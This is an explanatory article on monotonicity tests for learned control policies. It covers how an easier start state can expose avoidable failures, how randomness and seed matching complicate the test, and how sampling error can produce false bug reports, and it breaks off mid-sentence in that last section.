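# Monotonicity tests for learned policies

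## What is a monotonicity test, and why is it needed?

A monotonicity test is a way to find faults in a learned policy, which is a rule, now usually a neural network, that chooses an action in each situation. The tester runs the policy on two versions of a task, one easier than the other, and reports a fault if the policy does worse on the easier one. The method grew out of software testing, and researchers have tried it mostly on policies for simulated games and automated planning.

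Suppose a policy drives a car along a two-lane highway with three other cars, in a simulation without randomness, and finishes without crashing. The tester resets the simulation to the same starting state, removes one of the cars ahead, and runs the policy again, and this time it crashes.

Something is wrong with this policy, and seeing that takes no expertise in driving. The other cars keep to their lanes and speeds whatever happens around them, so removing one doesn't change where the remaining two go. The braking and lane changes that took the policy's car safely past three cars would therefore have taken it safely past two, but on the emptier road the policy did something else. A neural network can easily do this, because deleting a car changes the network's input, and nothing in ordinary training forces the new output to be as safe as the old one. The argument holds even if the first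 drive was slow or came within a metre of a truck, because it doesn't require knowing the best way to drive through either scene.

The example simplifies Highway, a small driving game that Eniser, Gros and colleagues built for *Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (2022) to try out the idea. In Highway, cars also enter and leave the road at random.

### Policies, states and runs

A state, written *s*, is a full description of the situation at one moment. On the highway, it would list the position and speed of every car. The policy, written π, picks an action in that state, and a program called a simulator takes the state and action and returns the next state. Repeating these steps produces a sequence of states and actions called a run. A tester doesn't need to know how the simulator works internally, but must be able to set it to a chosen state, because the test edits the state from which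 a run starts.

The failure condition is the event the policy must avoid, here a crash. A run fails if that event occurs at any point, and otherwise succeeds.

Most simulators include chance events, such as an engine delivering slightly more or less thrust or a new car appearing. The program draws these events from a stream of numbers that look random but depend entirely on one starting number, the seed. With the seed fixed, the same policy started in the same state produces the same run every time. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this in its definition of a test case, which is a start state together with the key that determines all the randomness in the simulator. If the seed varies, a policy π fails from a given state *s* with some probability, written P(π, *s*). The lowest failure probability that any policy could achieve from *s* is written P\*(*s*). On the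 highway without randomness, both numbers are either 0 or 1.

A failure is avoidable if some other policy would not have failed from the same state. In the deterministic case, this means that P(π, *s*) is 1 and P\*(*s*) is 0. If P\*(*s*) is also 1, the failure is unavoidable, and retraining cannot remove it.

### Why a crash is not yet a fault

Testing requires a way to decide whether the observed behaviour is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (2026) describes the lack of a reliable oracle, known as the oracle problem, as a central challenge in testing machine-learning components. The paper gets around this by using a model checker, a program that computes exact answers from a mathematical model of the task. This works well when such a model exists and is small enough to analyse, which usually isn't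 the case for a policy that acts in a large simulated world.

The obvious substitute is the failure condition itself. In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, the oracle is a function that takes in the record of a run and returns pass or fail. This shows whether a crash happened, but not whether the policy was at fault. Traffic can box a car in so that every available action ends in a collision, and a two-legged robot can start so far off balance that no movement of its joints will keep it upright. To tell such cases from real mistakes, the tester would have to compare P(π, *s*) with P\*(*s*), which requires knowing what the best possible policy achieves. As Eniser and colleagues point out, this defeats the purpose of testing. Testing is attractive because it takes little compute and works on large problems, whereas computing optimal behaviour takes a lot of compute and is infeasible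 on large problems.

Much of the work on testing decision-making systems consists of searching for situations that end in failure. According to Eniser and colleagues, this work implicitly assumes that a correctly designed system can always avoid failing. They credit Steinmetz and colleagues with noticing this gap shortly before them. If the assumption is false, somebody still has to sort the avoidable failures from the unavoidable ones.

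In *Discovering Avoidable Planner Failures of Autonomous Vehicles using Counterfactual Analysis*, Nishiyama, Ynocente Castro and colleagues (2020) tried to count how many of a planner's collisions were unavoidable. They tested a hand-written driving planner at simulated road intersections, where learned policies controlled the other vehicles. After each collision, they rewound the simulation by two seconds and tried up to 100 other settings of the planner's own parameters. If none of those prevented the collision, they handed the car to a separate driver that they had trained to avoid collisions. In a crossing scene with varied traffic, 15,000 simulations produced 235 collisions. Different settings would have prevented 102 of them and the substitute driver another 53. Neither method prevented the other 80, about a third. In a scene where an oncoming vehicle turned across the planner's path,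 neither method prevented 15 of 153 collisions, a much lower share.

The remaining collisions are "unavoidable" only in the sense that two particular attempts to avoid them, each starting two seconds before impact, failed. A better driver or an earlier start might have prevented some of them. Others clearly could not have been avoided, including one group in which the other car had left its course and driven straight at the planner's car.

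Enişer (2025) gives a stricter count in *Specifying and Fuzzing Machine-Learning Models*, a dissertation that extends the 2022 work. One of its games is LunarLander, in which a policy fires engines to set a spacecraft down on its legs. For each state from which the trained policy crashed, Enişer searched the possible sequences of actions for up to 15 minutes. At least half of the crashes were unavoidable. The proportion is so high partly because the test states came from random actions, which easily put the lander beyond rescue, so it can't be assumed to hold for landing in general. If a tester had reported every crash in this experiment as a fault, at least half of the reports would have been false alarms.

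### Testing without the right answer

Software testers ran into the same difficulty decades ago with ordinary programs. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) starts from Elaine Weyuker's 1982 observation that many programs have no practical oracle, meaning a way to check whether an output is correct. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can tell by inspection whether the program's route is the shortest. But if every link has the same length in both directions, the shortest distance from *x* to *y* must equal the shortest distance from *y* to *x*. So the tester runs the program again with the endpoints swapped. If the two distances differ, the tester knows that at least one is wrong without knowing the correct distance.

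Chen and colleagues demonstrate it on a program with a deliberate error, a line that overwrites a stored distance even when the new one is longer. On a small network, the program returns a distance of 34 for one pair of points, which looks reasonable. They reveal the error by swapping the endpoints and by splitting the route at an intermediate point (the lengths of the two parts must add up to the whole).

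Chen and colleagues called the approach metamorphic testing. It checks how the outputs for related inputs compare, instead of checking each output against a known answer. A mismatch shows that the program is wrong, provided that the relation between the outputs must hold, but a pass is weak evidence that it is right, since a program could return the same wrong distance in both directions. They also objected that testers normally set aside tests that the program passes, although those tests are useful for creating new ones.

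To apply this to policies, someone has to supply the relation. For neural networks that drive, several groups based it on common sense about single outputs. In *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) describe DeepRoad, which repaints a road image with rain or snow and checks that the network's output stays the same. They warn that the repainted image is not guaranteed to mean the same thing to a driver, so a test of this kind can mark correct behaviour as wrong. Other relations encode driving rules, such as slowing down by a quarter in rain.

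All of these require someone who already knows how the right action changes when the scene does, and for most tasks nobody knows that. With one car gone from the highway, it might be fine for the policy to speed up, change lanes or carry on as before. It is also hard to judge a drive that goes on for many more steps from a single action, since a slightly odd lane change may be harmless and an ordinary one may put the car in a position that is hard to get out of.

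Eniser and colleagues moved the comparison from the action to the outcome of the whole run. Their test checks only whether each run ends in failure, so the policy can act quite differently in the two scenes. The expected ordering of outcomes comes from the difficulty of the start states. If one state is a relaxed version of another, meaning that whatever could be achieved from the original can also be achieved from it, then a policy that succeeds from the original should also succeed from the relaxed one. To apply this to driving, a tester needs to know that a road with fewer cars is no harder to get through, but doesn't need to know how to drive on it.

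### The two directions of the test

A monotonicity violation is a pair of states where the policy does worse on the easier one. After a run, a tester can look for such a pair in one of two ways, depending on how the run ended.

If the policy succeeded, the tester relaxes the state and looks for a failure. In the highway example, the policy succeeds with three cars but crashes with two. Chen and colleagues had this kind of follow-up to a passed test in mind, and it can reveal failures that the original set of test states did not contain.

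If the policy failed, the tester tightens the state, making it harder, and checks whether the policy now succeeds. (The original papers call the harder state "unrelaxed".) Suppose the policy crashes on a road with two cars. The tester adds a third and runs it again, and the policy gets through. The same driving would have worked with two cars, so the first crash was avoidable. Tightening can therefore pick out, from the failures that an ordinary search finds, crashes for which the policy was definitely to blame.

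Either way the finding has the same form, and the fault lies at the easier state. In a simulator with randomness, both runs must use the same seed for the comparison to work like this on single runs. The possible results are:

| Run from the harder state | Run from the easier state | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| succeeds | fails | violation: the failure was avoidable |
| fails | succeeds | nothing, as one would expect this |
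| fails | fails | nothing: either failure may be unavoidable |
| succeeds | succeeds | nothing |

One sentence in the introduction to Enişer's dissertation reverses the direction of the test. In that sentence, a policy is faulty if it succeeds from the relaxed state and fails more often from the original. Even a perfect policy could behave that way (the second row of the table), because the original state is harder. The formal proposition later in the dissertation and its proof have the correct direction.

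The size of the change matters whether it makes the state easier or harder. If a policy handles a state well, clearing the road completely is unlikely to make it crash, and if it handles the state badly, filling the road with traffic is unlikely to help. Eniser and colleagues therefore make one small change at a time, so that the two states stay close in difficulty and the test has a chance of revealing a mistake by the policy.

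There is good reason to think that trained policies often do worse on easier tasks. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, took agents trained on Atari video games and ran them on altered versions of the same games, most of them simplified. In one, a chicken has to cross a motorway on which all the cars have stopped. The agents' scores fell on most of the altered games. Agents trained with IMPALA held up best among those that work from raw pixels, but they still lost more than half their score on 10 of 15 games. People who had practised the originals for a quarter of an hour or less improved their scores on 13 of the 15. Blüml and colleagues attribute the agents' losses to learned shortcuts. In Pong, for example, an agent can follow the opponent's paddle instead of the ball, because the two normally move together,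 and it then plays badly when the opponent stands still.

These experiments resemble a monotonicity test, but they don't guarantee that the new version is at least as easy as the original. They compare average scores over many games and often change how the game behaves, whereas a monotonicity test changes only the starting state. The evidence that a version is simpler comes from its design and from how people scored on it. That evidence is mostly persuasive, as when cars are made stationary, but human scores fell on two of the 15 games. One of these had a different maze, and the other had extra police cars chasing the player in return for larger rewards. On games like those, an agent's score could drop simply because the new version was harder.

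## When should an easier start never lower success?

To rule out that explanation, a tester needs a definition of "easier" that doesn't depend on how well people or agents happen to score. Eniser and colleagues base theirs on what policies can achieve. A state *t* relaxes a state *s* if for every policy π there is a policy π′ that succeeds from *t* under every seed under which π succeeds from *s*. In symbols:

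∀π ∃π′ ∀*r*: π succeeds from *s* under seed *r* ⇒ π′ succeeds from *t* under seed *r*

On the highway, *s* could be the road with three other cars and *t* the same road with two. For any way of driving among the three cars, there must be a way of driving among the two that avoids a crash whenever the first does.

π′ may depend on π, but it must be the same for all seeds. If it could differ between seeds, one could choose it to suit chance events that no real driver can foresee, such as a car pulling out.

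### Why success on the harder state is enough

In an environment without randomness, each policy has exactly one run from each state, so the definition doesn't need seeds. Suppose that *t* relaxes *s* and that the policy under test, π, succeeds from *s*. The definition applies to every policy, so some policy π′ succeeds from *t*. If π itself fails from *t*, that failure was avoidable because π′ succeeds from the same state.

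The proof doesn't construct π′ or show how it drives. The only fact it uses about π is that π succeeds from *s*, so π can be a poor driver that succeeded by luck.

A state is solvable if at least one policy succeeds from it. Under this definition of relaxation, and without randomness, a solvable state *t* relaxes every other state, because the policy that solves *t* can always serve as π′. As Eniser and colleagues point out, all solvable states therefore relax one another. For example, a packed motorway that a superb driver could just get through relaxes an empty one, even though it isn't easier in the ordinary sense.

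This is harmless, because the proof relies only on *t* being solvable. If a policy crashes on the packed motorway where a superb driver would not have, the crash was avoidable, whatever happened on the empty road.

In practice, a relaxation is useful only if someone can establish it without solving the easier state from scratch. Testers can't compare just any two states, because they don't know whether a state such as the packed motorway is solvable. Deleting a car from a road that the policy has just got through avoids this problem. The policy's run shows that the original road is solvable, and a simple argument about traffic shows that the emptier road is too.

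### The best policy and the tested policy

The claim that relaxing a state never worsens the best achievable result, P\*(*t*) ≤ P\*(*s*), sounds similar to the claim that it never worsens the result of the policy under test, P(π, *t*) ≤ P(π, *s*).

The statement about the best achievable result follows from the definition. Let π be a policy with the lowest possible probability of failing from *s*, P\*(*s*). By the definition, some policy π′ succeeds from *t* on every seed where π succeeds from *s*. So π′ fails from *t* with probability at most P\*(*s*), and the best policy from *t* fails no more often than π′.

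A perfect policy would satisfy P(π, *t*) ≤ P(π, *s*) because its failure probabilities are the lowest possible. The policy under test is a trained network, which is not guaranteed to satisfy this inequality.

The test relies on the difference between the two statements. If π fails more often from the easier state, then

P(π, *t*) > P(π, *s*) ≥ P\*(*s*) ≥ P\*(*t*)

so π does worse from *t* than the best policy would. Suppose that π crashes in 10% of runs from *s* and in 15% of runs from *t*. Some policy crashes in at most 10% of runs from *t*, so the excess is at least five percentage points. The true excess may be much larger, because the best policy might crash in only 1% of runs. The tester can establish the five points without knowing that figure (though measuring the 10% and the 15% takes many runs).

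### Copying the actions

Showing that one state relaxes another requires explaining how π′ would succeed. Usually, π′ would copy π. In the highway example, it brakes and changes lanes at the same moments as π.

For copying to work, every action that π took must still be available from the easier state and must have the same effect on everything that matters for the failure condition. Chance events must also turn out the same way, and nothing new must appear in the path of the copied run.

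One game variation by Blüml and colleagues breaks the condition about available actions. In the original River Raid, the player flies a jet along a river and shoots at targets, but in the variation the jet can shoot only when an obstacle is otherwise unavoidable. A player therefore can't copy a successful run from the original game into the variation if that run included any other shot. The variation may still be easier for most players, but someone would have to show this another way.

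The same reasoning appears in a more formal shape in operations research. Jiang and Powell (2014), in *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Monotone Value Functions*, study problems in which a decision-maker collects rewards over a fixed number of steps. They split a state into a quantity *m*, such as the energy in a battery, and everything else, *i*, such as prices and weather. One state ranks at least as high as another if *i* is the same and *m* is at least as large. They prove that the best achievable expected total never falls as the rank rises, provided that three conditions hold:

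- From a higher-ranked state, the same action and the same chance event lead to a next state that still ranks at least as high.
- From a higher-ranked state, the same action earns at least as much reward, and finishing in a higher-ranked state is worth at least as much.
- The chance events at the next step don't depend on *m*.

The reasoning can work backwards from the last step, where the higher-ranked state is worth at least as much by the second condition. One step earlier, any given action earns at least as much from the higher-ranked state and leads to a state that ranks at least as high, which we have just shown is worth at least as much. Since this is true of every action, it is also true of the best one. The same argument applies to each earlier step, back to the start.

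To apply this to crashes, let a run's total reward be −1 if it has crashed by the end and 0 otherwise. The highest achievable expected total reward from *s* is then −P\*(*s*), so the result becomes P\*(*t*) ≤ P\*(*s*). The second condition now requires that a crashed state never rank above one without a crash.

Jiang and Powell describe the intuition as "more is better" and connect it to free disposal, economists' term for being able to throw away a surplus at no cost. They also mention problems in which holding stock costs nothing. Both ideas help distinguish sound relaxations from doubtful ones, as the fuel example below shows.

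A simulation relation pairs two states so that every step from one has a matching step from the other. For planning problems, *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* uses such relations to design tests automatically.

π′ may need memory to copy π. If π brakes because of the third car, π′ has to brake at the same moment on a road where that car is missing, so it must keep track of where the car would have been. Eniser and colleagues restrict their definition to policies that choose each action from the current state alone, but note that one could lift this restriction. The restriction doesn't change the lowest failure probability, at least with finitely many states and actions, because some policy without memory then does as well as any policy with it.

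A tester with a simulator can record the actions from a successful run from the harder state and replay them from the easier state under the same seed. If the replay succeeds where the policy failed, those actions would have avoided the failure under that seed, and the tester needs no general argument about difficulty. If the replay fails, the easier state may still be solvable another way.

### Cars, fuel, deadlines and lower ground

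Removing a car from Highway passes these checks easily, because the other cars don't react and the tested car has the same five actions with or without the removed car. Only the way new cars enter still needs checking. If the game adds cars only where there is a gap, removing one car may make room for another, possibly right in the path of the copied manoeuvre.

Eniser and colleagues also suggest adding resources such as fuel. If fuel is only a number that falls with each action, copying works and the surplus stays in the tank. If fuel has weight, copying can fail. Suppose a 1,000 kg lander is 30 metres above the Moon, falling at 10 metres per second, with an engine that produces up to 3,600 newtons of thrust. Full thrust slows it by 3.6 metres per second every second, but lunar gravity offsets about 1.6 of that. At the net deceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the lander stops after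 10²/(2 × 2) = 25 metres, which is 5 metres above the surface.

With another 200 kg of fuel, the same thrust gives only 3.0 metres per second squared, or 1.4 after gravity, and the stopping distance grows to almost 36 metres. The lander hits the ground at about 4 metres per second, and no policy can prevent this because the engine is already at full power. (The calculation ignores the weight of fuel burned on the way down.) In Jiang and Powell's terms, the extra fuel has a holding cost. If the lander could dump it instantly, disposal would be free and the relaxation would be sound again.

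A later deadline can safely be treated as an easier start when the task is to finish something. A courier who delivers a parcel by noon would also meet a one o'clock deadline with the same actions. Enişer extends this to time windows. If an action is possible only between two moments, every old plan still works after the window is widened.

Lowering the ground under a lunar lander is a harder case. Eniser and colleagues relax states in LunarLander this way because it gives the lander more time. They argue that, in both LunarLander and Highway, "the same decisions avoid a crash" from the relaxed state. But if the policy originally set the lander down gently and the ground is now five metres lower, the same thrusts bring it almost to a halt five metres up. With the engines off, it then falls and lands at √(2 × 1.6 × 5) = 4 metres per second, which may well be a crash.

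The state is probably still easier, but showing this requires a different policy. The lander could first descend the extra five metres at its starting speed by firing the engine just hard enough to balance gravity. It would then have its original velocity and be as high above the new surface as it originally was above the old one, so it could copy the original landing.

Even this argument works cleanly only if the lander starts by moving straight down without rotating. In the game it starts with a random velocity, so it may drift sideways over different terrain during the extra descent. The engine is either on or off and delivers a slightly random force, so the lander can hold its speed only approximately. The simulator's random variation also depends partly on the number of steps so far, so the copied thrusts, which now come later, are varied differently even with the same seed. It is very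 plausible that lower ground helps, but the argument doesn't prove this for each seed, as the definition requires.

In BipedalWalker, a game in which a two-legged robot crosses rough terrain, Eniser and colleagues relax a state by smoothing the ground. Copying the actions from the rougher start fails here as well, because a movement that pushed off from a bump now meets a lower surface. A more convincing argument is that a robot able to walk over rough ground can generally find a way to walk over smooth ground. This argument is weaker when the robot starts off balance, with a foot braced against the bump that the tester removes.

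### Changes that only look easier

In the definition, a policy chooses its actions from the full state, but many real systems see only part of it. An obstacle can then be useful. For example, a warehouse robot might get one attempt to stop at a charging dock it can't see. The seed places the dock either 5 or 10 metres along a corridor, with equal probability. A crate always stands beside the dock, so the robot drives until it sees the crate, steers around it and docks, which works under every seed.

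Removing the crate makes the path clearer, but the wall then looks the same at 5 metres as at 10. A policy that tries to dock at 5 metres succeeds on half the seeds, as does one that tries at 10. No policy limited to what the robot can see does better, so the lowest failure probability among such policies rises from 0 to ½. A tester who treated the crate only as an obstacle would blame the robot for failures it could not have avoided.

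Pong leads to the opposite conclusion. Hiding the opponent's paddle also removes the cue that agents follow, but the ball is still on the screen and another policy could still return it, so the loss is a real fault. Inspecting the network may not reveal which cue it relies on. For one kind of agent, Blüml and colleagues report that maps of the influential image regions highlight the ball and both paddles.

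An easier start can lower success if other agents react to the change. The standard example is Braess's paradox, which the mathematician Dietrich Braess described in 1968, where a new road can slow everyone down. Suppose that 4,000 drivers travel from a start to a destination through either town A or town B. The road from the start to A and the road from B to the destination are narrow, and each takes *N*/100 minutes when *N* drivers use it. The road from the start to B and the road from A to the destination are wide, and each takes 45 minutes regardless of traffic. A very short road connects A to B, but it is closed.

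With the connecting road closed, the drivers split evenly, and each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes. When it opens, a driver can take both narrow roads, which at first takes 20 + 20 = 40 minutes. Drivers keep switching until all 4,000 use both narrow roads and each trip takes 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. Nobody gains by switching back, because either old route now takes 85 minutes.

| Route of the tested car | Connecting road closed | Connecting road open, after others adapt |
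|---|---|---|
| through A only | 65 minutes | 85 minutes |
| through B only | 65 minutes | 85 minutes |
| through A, then B | not possible | 80 minutes |

Suppose a policy navigates one of these cars, and an arrival after more than 70 minutes counts as a failure. The policy succeeds with the road closed, but no policy can succeed with it open once the other drivers have adapted. This happens even though opening a road looks like a relaxation, since the car can ignore it and take its old route. If the other drivers had kept to their old routes, the tested car could have repeated its old run or saved 25 minutes by taking the new road.

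Simulators with reactive traffic carry the same risk on a smaller scale. In the intersection tests by Nishiyama and colleagues, learned policies controlled the surrounding vehicles. If a tester deleted one vehicle, the others could speed up or turn earlier, and the copied actions would then be carried out in different traffic.

A change can also alter the task itself. Postponing a deadline helps a courier, but it makes things harder for a robot that has to stay upright until time runs out, because the robot can still fall during the original period and now also during the extra time. If a car has to park behind the last vehicle in a row, deleting that vehicle moves the goal forward, perhaps to a much tighter space.

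Other proposals rely on rules that have exceptions. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) estimates the difficulty of a test case from the task description. It treats games as harder when they have more obstacles or enemies, and control problems as harder when the start is farther from the stable state. Rules that are usually right are useful for finding failures, but a monotonicity test needs a rule without exceptions. In Frozen Lake, where the agent walks across a grid without falling into holes, removing a hole meets this standard because a path that avoided all the holes also avoids the remaining ones, but starting a control problem closer to the stable state does not always meet it.

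In the game Cart Pole, a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. In *Gimitest*, Gross, Mazouni and colleagues (2026) treat a start with a smaller pole angle as easier because the pole is then closer to its stable state. They found more than 100 cases in which the policy balanced the pole from the larger angle but failed from the smaller one.

A smaller angle is not easier at every speed of rotation, and they give no argument that it is. In the standard game, a run fails once the pole leans more than 12 degrees to either side. Suppose the pole leans 10 degrees to the right and is swinging quickly to the left. The cart has 22 degrees in which to stop it. If the tester sets the angle to zero and leaves the speed unchanged, only 12 degrees remain, and at some speeds that is too little. The assumption that a smaller angle is easier is much more convincing for a pole that starts almost at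 rest. The number of real faults among the 100 cases therefore depends on how fast the pole was rotating in each.

### Checking a proposed relaxation

Before using a relaxation in a test, it is worth working through these questions:

1. Are the failure condition, the goal, the time limit and the available actions the same from both states? If success means lasting until a deadline, a later deadline counts as harder.
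2. Which policy would succeed from the easier state? If the answer is to copy the old actions, follow them to the end of the run and check what happens after the last one. If copying fails, describe another policy in enough detail for someone to object to it.
3. Does anything else react? Replay the same actions from both states under the same seed and compare the positions of everything that the change was not meant to affect. A difference means that other agents have responded or that the random events have shifted.
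4. What does the policy observe in each state? If the change removes information, check whether the policy could get it from another source.
5. Over what range does the argument hold? For Cart Pole, one could restrict the test to poles that start nearly at rest. For the lander, one could exclude starts with a lot of sideways speed.
6. Is there a version of the task small enough to solve exactly? If so, compute the lowest failure probability from both states. A single pair in which it is higher from the supposedly easier state refutes the relaxation.

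## Why does chance in the environment complicate the test?

If the simulator has no randomness and the relaxation is sound, when a policy succeeds from the harder state but fails from the easier one, the failure is due to a flaw in the policy. With randomness, the policy can also fail through bad luck, for example because a car pulled out in front of it on this run but wouldn't on the next.

To deal with this, the tester can either run the policy many times from each state and compare how often it fails, or fix the random seed and compare single runs. Fixing the seed is much faster but tests something slightly different.

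### Bugs and seed-bugs

Eniser and colleagues define a separate kind of fault for each approach. A state *s* is a bug if the policy is more likely to fail from it than the best possible policy is, that is, if P(π, *s*) > P\*(*s*). A seed-bug is a single run in which the policy fails from *s* under some seed *r*, although another policy would have succeeded from *s* under the same seed.

Their Proposition 3 connects both kinds of fault to the monotonicity test. Let *t* be a state that relaxes state *s*, so *t* is easier than *s*.

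1. If π fails more often from *t* than from *s*, then *t* is a bug.
2. If π succeeds from *s* and fails from *t* under the same seed, then the run from *t* is a seed-bug.

The first part follows from the chain of inequalities in the previous section. Since P(π, *t*) > P(π, *s*) ≥ P\*(*s*) ≥ P\*(*t*), the state *t* is a bug by definition.

For the second part, the relaxation guarantees that some policy π′ succeeds from *t* under every seed under which π succeeds from *s*, including this one. Since π failed from *t* under this seed, that run is a seed-bug.

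The first part uses the relaxation only to show that P\*(*t*) ≤ P\*(*s*), meaning that the lowest achievable failure probability is no higher from the easier state *t* than from *s*. It would still hold if the tester knew only this inequality, which is a weaker condition than the seed-by-seed definition. Suppose the only way forward from each state is through a door, and the door from *s* is safe only under even-numbered seeds while the door from *t* is safe only under odd-numbered ones. The best policy fails half the time from either state, so the weaker condition holds and the first part still works. But under seed 2, a policy that gets through from *s* fails from *t*, as any policy would. A tester who compared single runs would wrongly report a seed-bug.

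The seed-by-seed condition is hard to prove for the lunar lander on lower ground, so a tester can trust a difference in failure rates more than a difference between two single runs.

Every bug produces seed-bugs, where the policy fails under a seed and the best policy succeeds under the same seed. Suppose that from some state the policy fails under 30% of seeds and the best policy fails under 10%. Both can fail together under at most 10% of seeds, so under at least 20% the policy fails and the best policy succeeds. A tester who tries only one seed can easily miss these, so passing a single-seed test is weak evidence that the state is not a bug.

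### When the right choice fails

A seed-bug is not necessarily a bug because, as Eniser and colleagues explain, the decisions that cause a failure under one seed may be the right ones under others.

In the harder state, only the right door is open, and it is safe under 10% of seeds. The easier state also opens the left door, which is safe under the other 90%. The policy can't see which door is safe. The easier state relaxes the harder one because a policy can still go right and succeed under the same 10% of seeds.

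The best policy goes right in the harder state, where it has no choice, and left in the easier one. Its runs turn out as follows:

| | Right door safe (10% of seeds) | Left door safe (90% of seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| Harder state, policy goes right | succeeds | fails |
| Easier state, policy goes left | fails | succeeds |

For 10% of seeds, the policy succeeds from the harder state and fails from the easier one. The test reports a seed-bug each time, which is correct under the definition because a policy that went right would have survived. But a policy that doesn't know the seed can't do better than going left, which fails from the easier state 10% of the time, so the state is not a bug. Retraining the policy to go right would raise its failure rate to 90%.

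The same problem can affect other tests that fix the seed. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* describes a way to build a set of tests useful for many policies. The method runs a group of policies on each candidate test, discards the test if all of them fail, and otherwise scores its difficulty as the share that fail. If nine of ten policies sensibly go left in the two-door state and one goes right, then under an unlucky seed the nine fail and the one passes. The difficulty score is 0.9, the highest possible with ten policies, so the method would favour a test that only the worst policy passes.

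How often this happens depends on how strongly chance events the policy can't foresee affect the outcome. It seems to be rare in LunarLander. Eniser and colleagues took the seed-bugs their test had found there and ran the policy 50 times from each state in every pair. In 98% of cases, it failed more often from the easier state. Enişer later obtained 99% with 30 runs per state. These samples are small, but if the policy had done equally well from both states, it would have failed more often from the easier one less than half the time. Most of the seed-bugs in that game were therefore probably bugs too.

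### Why the same seed can bring different luck

The second part of Proposition 3 also relies on the seed. Fixing the seed fixes the list of random numbers but not which event receives which number, because the simulator takes the next number from the list whenever a chance event occurs.

Suppose that a driving game draws one number for each car at every step to decide whether that car leaves the road, and then one more to decide whether a new car enters. A car leaves if its number is below 0.05, and a new car enters if the last number is below 0.2. The seed produces the numbers 0.62, 0.41, 0.13 and 0.87. The tester runs the game once with three cars on the road and once with the second car removed:

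| Number | With three cars | With the second car removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.62 | first car stays | first car stays |
| 0.41 | second car stays | third car stays |
| 0.13 | third car stays | a new car enters |
| 0.87 | no new car enters | first car stays (next step) |

Removing one car has caused another to appear, even though the random seed and the rule for adding cars are the same. From this point on, every event uses a random number that would otherwise have gone to a different event. If the new car makes a crash unavoidable, the test counts the crash as a fault in the policy.

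Researchers who simulate epidemics have studied this problem because they also compare two versions of a simulation under one seed. In *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026) describe a trial of a vaccine that has no effect. The program still draws a number for each vaccinated person to check whether the vaccine worked. These extra draws shift all the later ones, so people fall ill and recover at different times than in the simulation without the vaccine. Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues (2024), in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers*, note that a purely beneficial measure can then appear to increase disease. In a policy test, an easier state can likewise appear to cause a crash.

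Even when the number of random draws stays the same, their timing can also matter. For example, the lander fires its copied thrusts later because the ground is lower.

The policy can also shift the draws by acting differently from the easier state. If a simulator draws a number only when an engine fires, one extra burst changes the strength of every later burst. The proof still holds because it depends on the copied run, which fires the engine at the original moments, receives the original numbers and succeeds. The policy's failure is therefore still a seed-bug, but it is less likely to be a bug, because the policy may have had worse luck after the extra burst.

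None of this affects the first part of Proposition 3. As Buffalo and colleagues point out, each version of a simulation still has the correct probabilities on its own, and only the matching between the two versions goes wrong. A tester who compares failure rates over many seeds needs more runs if the chance events don't match, but the comparison is still fair.

### Giving each event its own number

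The classic remedy is to give the simulator a separate list of random numbers, called a stream, for each kind of event. In the driving game, one stream would decide which cars leave and another whether a new car enters. Removing a car would then not affect the draws for new cars, but it would still shift the draws for the remaining cars. If the second car were removed, the third would receive its number. Buffalo and colleagues warn that it is hard to foresee how finely one has to divide the events.

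Klein and colleagues go further with a program that gives every kind of decision its own stream and sets each stream to a known position at the start of every time step. The program then draws a row of numbers in which each individual has a permanent place, so when one individual disappears, its number goes unused and the others keep theirs.

Buffalo and colleagues recommend dropping the list. Their program calculates each random number directly from the seed and a label for the event, such as "does car 3 leave at step 12?". The same event then gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it.

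All of these remedies require changes to the simulator's code, whereas the test otherwise needs only to set a state and run the policy. They also leave some events in one run with no match in the other, such as a car entering a gap that exists in only one of the runs. For the lander on lower ground, the tester would first have to decide which thrust in the longer descent corresponds to which thrust in the original.

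Before changing the code, a tester can use the replay check from the previous section to see whether the problem exists. To rule out other causes, the tester can follow the ineffective vaccine example and make a change that can't matter, such as adding a parked car far beyond the end of the route. If anything else in the replayed run changes, the random numbers have shifted. An identical run is encouraging, but the numbers could still shift after other changes.

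### What pairing the runs gains

Matching luck is also useful to a tester who compares failure rates, because it makes the difference between the states easier to see. Let *X* be 1 if the policy fails from the harder state under a given seed and 0 if it succeeds, and let *Y* be the same for the easier state. With *M* seeds, the variance of the measured difference in failure rates is

[Var(*X*) + Var(*Y*) − 2 Cov(*X*, *Y*)] / *M*

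The last term, the covariance, is positive if the policy tends to fail from both states under the same seeds. It is zero if the runs are independent.

Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from the harder state and 20% from the easier one. The variances of *X* and *Y* are 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 and 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. With independent runs, the sum in the brackets is 0.25. In the best case for pairing, every seed on which the policy fails from the harder state also makes it fail from the easier one. Both runs then fail on 10% of seeds, the covariance is 0.10 − 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.08, and the sum falls to 0.09. The tester then gets the same precision with a little over a third as many runs.

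Klein and colleagues report that matching the draws cut the number of simulations needed by more than a factor of ten in some of their applications. They also found that reusing the seed without matching the draws usually helps little, because the two simulations diverge after their first difference. Even perfect matching may help policy tests less than it helps epidemic models, because a policy that reacts to a missing car with a different manoeuvre soon faces a different situation, where the same draws have different effects.

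### How sampling error produces false bugs

To use the first part of Proposition 3, the tester has to estimate two failure probabilities from a limited number of runs. If the estimates are poor, the test can report bugs that don't exist.

Suppose the policy fails 10% of the time from an easier state and no policy can do better, so the state is not a bug. The tester runs the policy from it 50 times and sees five failures, as expected. The policy's true failure rate from each of the harder states is 20%. A harder state will wrongly look better if the policy fails from it at most four times in 50 runs. This has a probability of about 1.85%, which seems small enough.

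But the tester doesn't stop at one comparison. In π-fuzz, the testing tool that Eniser and colleagues built, the settings are 50 runs per state and up to 500 comparisons, and a single harder state that looks better is enough to report a bug. With 500 harder states like these, the probability that at least one misleads the tester is

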